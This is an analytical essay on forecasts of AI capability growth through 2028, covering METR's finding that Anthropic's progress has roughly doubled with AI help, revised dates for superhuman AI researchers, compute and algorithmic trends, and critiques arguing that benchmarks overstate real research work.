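Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, whose training ended between July and October 2026. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. According to thezvi, the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, a pattern that could also fit the data from public models alone.

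Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, which put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference matters because doubling the rate of progress is one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

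METR guesses that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration comes from AI, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other events, such as a hiring spree or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration in late 2025, but Rodriguez notes that they don't explain why it lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research tasks from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter of them under human supervision, though most of its contribution still came from assisting researchers.

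This evidence is suggestive, but it would not be enough to support a figure like 80%, and the material that might is mostly secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

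Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because respondents gave them little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. METR had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey in May because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

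Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, progress could speed up by much less. Progress also depends on experiments, and faster staff do not create more computing power to run them. If the pace of progress rose with the fifth root of labour, for example, 12 times the labour would give 1.6 times the pace.

### From METR's estimate to a forecast of 2027

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combines METR's two central estimates, that progress is twice as fast and that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, into one number for the pace of progress attributable to AI. Adding the contributions gives 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8. Multiplying them, as is usually done with growth rates, gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, which matches the published figure of 1.7. The remaining factor, 2^0.2 or about 1.15, covers everything other than AI.

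METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes about 1.2 to 2.4 by the same method, even if the 80% is exact. The lower end would be a modest speed-up, like many forecasters had expected by now. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The result of 1.7 surprised even the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a fast pace below 4%.

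All the forecasters in the group now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that an AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
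| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone, so the change since August is larger than it looks. Lifland's median for automated coding alone had been 2030. The group says METR's report was the biggest reason for the change.

Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several methods:

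| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software research alone can sustain the feedback | 2027 |
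| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than six independent forecasts would be, because the methods share inputs. Most depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal figures or its employees' reports. The earliest date is the least reliable. The forecasters ran their model with many combinations of assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. That pace was very unlikely under the model, so these are extreme runs, and if the model was wrong about why the acceleration came so early, they may also be wrong about what happens next. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date moved later. They looked for the flaw in their model but reached no strong conclusion.

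Straight-line extrapolation is less vulnerable to this problem because it assumes no further speed-up from automation, and it still gives 2027. The forecast therefore requires only that the past year's pace continues and that the estimate of AI's current research taste is roughly right, not that a runaway feedback loop occurs.

### Whether experiments become the limit

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no significant bottleneck likely to hold back progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its view of them changed several times as new information came in. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

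If computing power for experiments does run short, research taste will matter more than coding speed. *TastyBench*, a post on how to measure taste in language models, calls it a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same computing power. A company could keep speeding up its research with a fixed stock of chips if AI's taste kept improving.

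AI still does worse than experienced researchers on one test of research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Fable 5's choices matched those of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between researchers. Researchers' preferences don't prove that a proposal is better, so the model may sometimes have been right to disagree. Judging proposals also differs from designing experiments, so the low score doesn't settle whether AI can get more research out of scarce computing power.

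### How solid the doubling is

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speedup across different analyses, though Rodriguez reports that almost all came out near 2. The estimate also depends on the choice of models, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may therefore have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier because others have already shown what works. Alternatively, its models may have been less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models, so that its scores understated its earlier progress. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested the catching-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced of the acceleration.

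The philosopher Toby Ord also gets 1.4, but by a different argument. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Treating that jump separately leaves a trend only 1.4 times as steep as before. With METR's 80% share, AI would then be speeding up progress about 1.3-fold (1.4^0.8), at the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year. Ord's objection would remove most of the surprise but still leave some acceleration. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Outsiders cannot check whether this is true.

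The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the gain to greater inputs. But inputs had been growing for years, so greater inputs explain an acceleration only if their growth sped up. METR rules this out for training compute. The computing power that Anthropic uses to run AI agents is a harder case. If the company gets more research done because it pays for many more agents, the gain comes from AI, as METR found, but also from spending. Better models would sustain such a gain only if they did more work for the same money. Otherwise, the feedback loop between AI and AI research would need ever larger budgets, and it would slow down when budget growth slowed.

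METR cautions, according to Infobae, that the baseline growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. If so, part of the doubling is a return to normal.

METR's result covers only well-specified, easily checked tasks, such as programming problems with a right answer. Nobody has shown that messier work sped up as much. The index can also miss progress. AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, although AI has been solving famous open problems in the field. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on mathematics at the upper end. This makes Anthropic's index a poorer guide to general capability, but Todd would still watch it more closely than Epoch's because coding and agent skills are most likely to start the feedback loop.

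## The case that progress continues at its recent rate

The simplest forecast extends the recent trend, assuming neither a runaway feedback loop nor a slowdown. This forecast is compatible with AI helping AI research. The trend already includes any help AI has given so far, and it stays straight if growing help from AI roughly offsets the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. The main evidence is that the scores of the best models across all companies have so far stayed close to the trend line.

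### How steady the trend has been

The recent rate dates from 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90% faster in April of that year, around the time companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024.

In the same data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Twelve points in ten months is about 14 a year, which matches Epoch's figure for the trend since late 2024. This is a fairly weak test because the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4. Even if Astra's score is exact, the true rate could be anywhere from 9 to 17 points a year.

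OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the index, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling of the time horizon, that is a doubling every 3.7 months, close to METR's November estimate of 3.6. OpenAI's rate is only 17% above Epoch's, whereas the pace of Anthropic's models nearly doubled, perhaps partly because they were catching up.

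Deciding which period counts as recent is harder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a forecast she made in January 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. Weeks later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that noisy figure literally but still judged her forecast much too conservative.

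### The growth of compute and algorithmic efficiency

Growing supplies of computing power and methods that get more out of it drive the trend. The table gives estimates for both. The first four are Epoch AI's, and the last is from Ho and colleagues, who also described the ECI.

| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
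| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5.5 months |
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 4.6 months |

Chip sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so growth has already slowed to reach its present rate. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

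Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold over the same year. Running an agent also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, and newer chips are better at both. Epoch expects this pace to slow.

Algorithmic efficiency is the least visible input to AI progress. Sixfold annual growth in efficiency means that a given level of capability takes a sixth as much training compute as it did a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training compute itself grows fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 30-fold. Algorithms account for 53% of the doublings in effective compute (log 6 ÷ log 30), and computing power accounts for 47%.

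Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. The largest training run known to Epoch by mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

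Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. This could also affect the sixfold figure, because Ho and colleagues infer efficiency by comparing models' capabilities with their training compute. If the percentage by which outsiders overestimate compute has grown over the years, algorithms have improved faster than sixfold, but if it has stayed constant, the growth rate is unaffected.

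A trend that depends mostly on algorithms is less exposed to shortages of chips and power. It is also harder to predict, because companies order chips and build data centres years ahead but cannot plan when they will discover better algorithms.

### Whether reinforcement learning has room to grow

The most specific argument for a slowdown concerns reinforcement learning. While a training method uses only a small share of the computing budget, a company can expand it many times over with almost no increase in total compute. Suppose that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, uses 99 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 units to 109, and a second tenfold increase raises it to 199. A third raises it to 1,099. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as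 fast as the whole budget.

The cheap training steps after pretraining brought large gains. Kaplan compared models' AECI scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. If an AECI point is worth as much as an ECI point, those 22 points correspond to 4.4 doublings of the time horizon, nearly all from those later steps. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

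Reinforcement learning alone would probably not sustain the recent rate of progress, but pretraining seems to be improving again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's published loss curve as nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then improving sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI's next internal model is better still. Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test text. If the improvement is real, it could make up for slower gains from reinforcement learning. Otherwise, a return to METR's original doubling time of seven months is plausible.

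### What the trend predicts for 2027 and 2028

Ethan Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, reports that the longest 50% time horizon in April 2026 was 17 hours. METR considers its older task suite unreliable above 16 hours. The table below extends the 17-hour figure at three doubling times, counting 40 work hours to a week and 2,000 to a year. These values are arithmetic, not a METR forecast.

| Doubling time | December 2026 | December 2027 | December 2028 |
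|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November 2026 estimate) | 79 hours (2 weeks) | 800 hours (5 months) | 8,100 hours (4 years) |
| 4.3 months (Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023) | 62 hours (1½ weeks) | 430 hours (2½ months) | 3,000 hours (1½ years) |
| 7 months (METR's original estimate, from 2019) | 38 hours (1 week) | 120 hours (3 weeks) | 400 hours (2½ months) |

Even the current level of capability is in dispute. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on AECI scores, that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Mollick mentions other studies that suggest 17 weeks or more, which is about 20 times as long. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the gap between these estimates equals a year and a half of progress.

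The steady trends in the table reach Kokotajlo's threshold for an Automated Coder later than his accelerating forecast does. He required an 80% horizon of one year of human work, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 8,000 hours because the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. His median date in August was November 2027. A steady trend reaches the threshold in December 2028 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, in June 2029 with 4.3 months, and in mid-2031 with seven. At the two faster rates, developers and evaluators would have 13 to 19 months longer to prepare than Kokotajlo expected, but they would still face an Automated Coder before 2030.

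### Foundation models

The best foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build chat products and agents, now do original research in some fields. thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In mathematics, the share of preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credit it with a substantial contribution.

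If the best ECI score rises 14 points a year from Astra's 166, it would reach about 184 at the end of 2027 and 198 at the end of 2028. At OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year, it would reach about 187 and 204 on those dates. Even at the slower rate, the gain by the end of 2027 would be 18 points, one and a half times the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Astra. The index does not show which new abilities that gain would bring.

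Existing abilities will also become cheaper and more widely available. Epoch estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Mollick gives the example of science questions that regularly stump graduate students. The cost of answering one correctly has dropped from 30 cents to 0.04 cents.

In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is six to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, the cyber abilities of the leading closed models at the end of 2027 will be freely available by the middle of 2028. Safeguards on a closed model can keep an ability out of general use only until open-weight models catch up, because developers can't restrict a model that people have already downloaded.

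### Agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for agents on the company's own research work. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks the agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight.

Percentages cannot rise in a straight line for long, so the odds (successes divided by failures) are better to extrapolate. In those seven months, the odds rose 2.9-fold for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones. If they rise by the same factors in each of the next two seven-month periods, agents will complete about 87% of the tasks in each group in December 2027. This assumes that researchers keep delegating similar work. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they hand over as the models improved. If they now choose harder tasks, the figures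 understate the progress.

There will also be many more agents. If the capacity to run them keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, it will be about ten times its mid-2026 level by the end of 2027. If growth slows to 2.6-fold a year, the rate for raw computing power, capacity will be about four times as large. These multiples apply to agents that need as much computation as today's, and a company may prefer to run fewer, larger ones.

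### Multimodal systems

Models now produce images that most people cannot reliably tell from photographs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that US adults correctly identified AI-generated images 71% of the time for early versions of the image generator Midjourney, but only 54% for models released since 2025, when guessing would give 50%. Video is further behind. Mollick asked Claude Opus 5.5 for a video of an otter using wifi on an aeroplane, and the model devised the script, images and music with the help of other online services, though the video had a few flaws.

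Some agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, and small errors in reading it add up. Suppose an agent reads each screen correctly 97% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will finish a 20-screen task 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). At 99.5% per screen, it will finish 90% of the time. A small gain in perception could therefore suddenly improve computer use.

The image results compare only two periods, so the forecast for images is rougher than the one for agents. People already do little better than chance at telling AI-generated images from real ones, so progress through 2027 will probably be most visible in video, computer use and robotics.

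Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 controls robots substantially better than its earlier models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a test in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, Fable 5.2 outperformed other frontier models and most systems built specifically for robots. It has also used physical robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. These tasks are short, so they don't show whether it could work unsupervised for a day.

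### How much fields differ

The projected horizons apply to software tasks and similar work, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ by orders of magnitude. A field where the horizon is a hundredth as long is 6.6 doublings behind, or two years and five months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. A field where it is a thousandth as long is more than three and a half years behind, so its horizon would be three hours when software horizons reach 3,000 hours at the end of 2028.

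AI performance varies widely even within AI research. At OpenAI, agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models to users. In one of the judgment tasks in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

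AI can also progress at different rates on different tasks. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If most of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning, AI has probably improved more slowly at such tasks than at software, and extending the software trend to them would predict progress too early.

### Power, money, data and chips

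Money looks like the first limit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, it would reach about $900 billion a year by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need reserves or outside financing to keep increasing it.

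Some spending trends cannot last. The value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has been doubling roughly every month, and it reached $2,400 a day for the median researcher in October 2026. Fourteen more doublings would bring the median to $39 million a day by December 2027.

Chip supply is growing more slowly than the leading companies plan to expand. Total chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre doubles every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The largest sites can keep outgrowing the market only by taking a rising share of the chips. Supply can still jump when production expands, as it did when Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

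Power limits individual sites sooner than it limits the industry. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. The largest site in mid-2026 had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. If the record for computing power kept doubling every seven months until the end of 2028 and chips became no more efficient, a single site would need more than 20 gigawatts. More efficient chips would reduce that, and companies can spread their computing over several sites.

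METR's review of Anthropic found no data shortage likely to hold back progress within 12 months, but this is weak evidence about 2028. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for new text but requires a supply of tasks with checkable answers.

Growth in compute will therefore probably slow before 2029, but the effect on the trend could be modest. If horizons grow in step with effective compute, and growth in training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year while algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the doubling time would lengthen from 4.3 months to 5.4. The slowdown would be larger if algorithmic progress also depended on abundant compute for experiments, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If algorithmic gains also fell to threefold a year, the doubling time would be 7.3 months, close to the rate METR first measured.

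## The case that benchmarks overstate progress in real work

Both the accelerating and the steady forecasts assume that test scores track what AI can do at work, and several critics reject this. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compares the forecasts with AI companies' records of their own research work. Others object to how METR designs and reports its tests.

Their combined argument is that testers choose benchmark tasks with clear instructions and a definite result because a program has to be able to score the answers. Much real work has neither. Benchmark tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who applies the benchmark trend to AI research as a whole is extending it from the work where AI improves fastest.

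METR had a similar concern when it introduced the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) wrote that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear" and proposed the time humans take to complete a task as a more meaningful unit. Using human times makes the scores easier to interpret but doesn't make the tasks more like real work.

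### Clean tasks and the 50% bar

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from five differences METR itself lists between test tasks and real ones. A program scores every test task, and none involves other agents as partners or competitors. Few test tasks limit resources, few punish a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. Lee adds that real tasks often depend on other tasks, that goals can shift during a project, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

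METR rated its tasks on 16 factors of this kind, which it calls messiness. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result. But the figure dates from early 2025, when the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR also found that success rose at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness lowered the scores without slowing the trend. METR scored even the messier tasks automatically, though, so they were still tidier than most office work.

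Witkin also suspects that models have memorised some answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest of METR's original task collections, have public solutions. Of the 35 task families in METR's study that Witkin could trace, 11 had public solutions and another 10 used public tasks. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus views the tasks more favourably, noting that most are unpublished and that experts built them with "admirable care". Both descriptions can be true. Memorised answers would raise scores, but they would distort the trend only if they helped newer models more than older ones.

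Another criticism is that METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks, ended up with about three usable attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewards slow work. However, METR also paid bonuses for success and speed. On a task that took people four hours on average, the fastest person at $75 an hour earned a $300 bonus, equal to four extra hours of pay. Any remaining slowness would make the horizons too long, but if it was similar for short and long tasks, the doubling time would stay the same. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of METR's authors has replied to the methodological critics and thinks the central findings hold.

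After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that generative AI's main weakness has been unreliability. METR's 80% horizons are about a quarter as long as its 50% horizons, so at a doubling time of 4.3 months, models reach a given task length at 80% success about nine months after they reach it at 50%. The delay is much longer for stricter standards. In the earlier example, a model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours had a 99% horizon of 71 seconds, a difference of 7.7 doublings, or 33 months at that rate. METR does not measure 99% horizons, so nobody knows whether they grow at the same rate.

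Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose an agent completes 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher four hours, and checking each result takes an hour. Delegating a task then saves about 50 minutes on average (0.46 × 4 hours, minus 1 hour). At a success rate of 25%, it saves nothing. Hidden mistakes reduce the savings because they make checking take longer. Users can save more time by learning which tasks to delegate, since a model tends to succeed or fail repeatedly on the same tasks.

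### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

In September and November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents complete the research tasks its staff give them. In November, it reported a rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on longer ones, but this rise hides wide differences between types of work.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the highest and lowest figures in the table are from 1 August to 18 October. The broad categories come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

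| Type of work | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, which runs finished models | 25% |

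The two lowest rates are for jobs that consist largely of programming, the field where benchmarks show some of the fastest progress. The critics' distinction between test tasks and real work therefore seems to apply within programming too. Writing code that has to fit into a company's existing systems is different from solving a self-contained exercise.

These rates are estimates. According to the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a human would need. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If those were mostly open-ended, the published rates cover only the work that is easiest to judge, and the rate for all delegated work could be lower. OpenAI updated its method for the November report, so the two reports' figures are not directly comparable.

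Human help also affects the result. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. METR's tests don't allow help, but they come with complete instructions. A researcher who expects to steer an agent may begin with a short, vague request, so an intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the agent lacked the ability to finish alone.

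The rise since March may partly reflect a change in what researchers delegate. If agents always completed 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference-code tasks, and monitoring grew from a quarter of the delegated work to half, overall success would rise from 38.5% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions better choices about what to delegate as a possible explanation. The figures could also understate progress, since OpenAI's September data show researchers delegating longer and more high-level work.

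Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer working with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The respondents work for the company that makes the model, and the choice was hypothetical, but such near-unanimous agreement would be unlikely if the model were of little use.

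### Naam's comparison

Naam turns the companies' data into time horizons and compares them with the horizons that forecasters infer from general capability scores. At 80% success, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents and nine minutes for Google's. Google's figure comes from a similar chart, covering a single period, that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The estimates from capability scores are about nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six hours for Google's, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

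The 16-minute figure also contrasts with OpenAI's September announcement that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true because an agent can complete some tasks that take a person days and still fail more than a fifth of the time on tasks that take half an hour.

Part of the gap arises because METR's hours are for newcomers to a project, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold correction reduces the gaps to 3.3-fold and 4.1-fold. Correcting by a factor of 18, the largest difference in METR's small test on its own code, would leave gaps of only about twofold. Naam acknowledges this problem but points out that his gaps are much larger than tenfold. How much of the correction applies depends on whose working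 time the classifier estimated, and OpenAI's September report refers only to "a human".

Impossible requests can also sharply shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes on well-posed tasks, but 15% of the requests it gets at work are bound to fail because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it must complete 94% of the rest (0.80 ÷ 0.85). It can do that only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon is a fifth as long, although the model is no worse. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such requests and for errors in the agents' tools, and says the uncertainty about this adjustment does not change the overall conclusions much.

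If the gap stays constant, it delays the forecasts but does not refute them. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Correcting for expertise shrinks the gap tenfold, which reduces the delay to about seven months. Naam accepts this reasoning and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His argument against the fast forecasts therefore depends on a second claim, that the gap is growing.

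### Whether the gap is growing

Naam reports that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend predicted. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The estimates in the table below treat each group of tasks as having a single length, its geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours), and use METR's type of curve, drawn through the two success rates for each month.

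| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The horizon at 50% success grew almost as fast as METR's trend since 2023, a doubling every 4.3 months, but the horizon at 80% success hardly grew. On these figures, the gap is roughly constant at 50% reliability and widening at 80%, so Naam and the forecasters would both be partly right.

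The 80% figures are much less certain because they lie far outside the range of the data. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes instead of 16. The estimate rises when the agents do worse because the curve becomes steeper. Naam's more detailed data should help, but a comparison from June to October covers only four months.

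A shift in what researchers delegate could produce the same pattern. As agents improve, staff may hand over vaguer requests of every length, and the resulting failures would keep the 80% horizon short while the 50% horizon grew. Or agents may in fact be slow to become reliable. OpenAI could help distinguish these explanations by running a fixed set of past requests through each new model, which would keep the mix of tasks the same. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about how to interpret the gap between OpenAI's real tasks and METR's tests.

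Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. OpenAI's 80% horizon would have to double 4.9 times to grow from 16 minutes to an eight-hour day. It would reach that length in July 2028 if it doubled every 4.3 months, in August 2029 at METR's original doubling time of seven months, and in 2034 at 19 months.

### Tests that come closer to research

METR's expenditure horizon measures AI performance as the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a person yield the same improvement. An AI often yields more on a small budget, but a person becomes the better value as the budget grows and the easy gains run out. The budget covers human labour, running the AI and computing power for experiments.

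The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the metric's first results, which come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time went into ideas that did not work.

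The AI models started from the March 2026 record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest horizon would pay for 22 hours of human work at METR's hourly rate, whereas the whole contest has taken an estimated $250,000 of human effort. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but found many unoriginal.

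The speedrun has a clear goal and a simple automatic score, so those features alone do not make a task easy for AI. The models had to find improvements that skilled volunteers had missed in a heavily optimised program. The result supports the critics' conclusion that benchmarks overstate research ability, but suggests that automatic scoring is only part of the reason. The study covers only older models working alone, so it is weak evidence about current ones, which may be much better at open-ended problems. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8.

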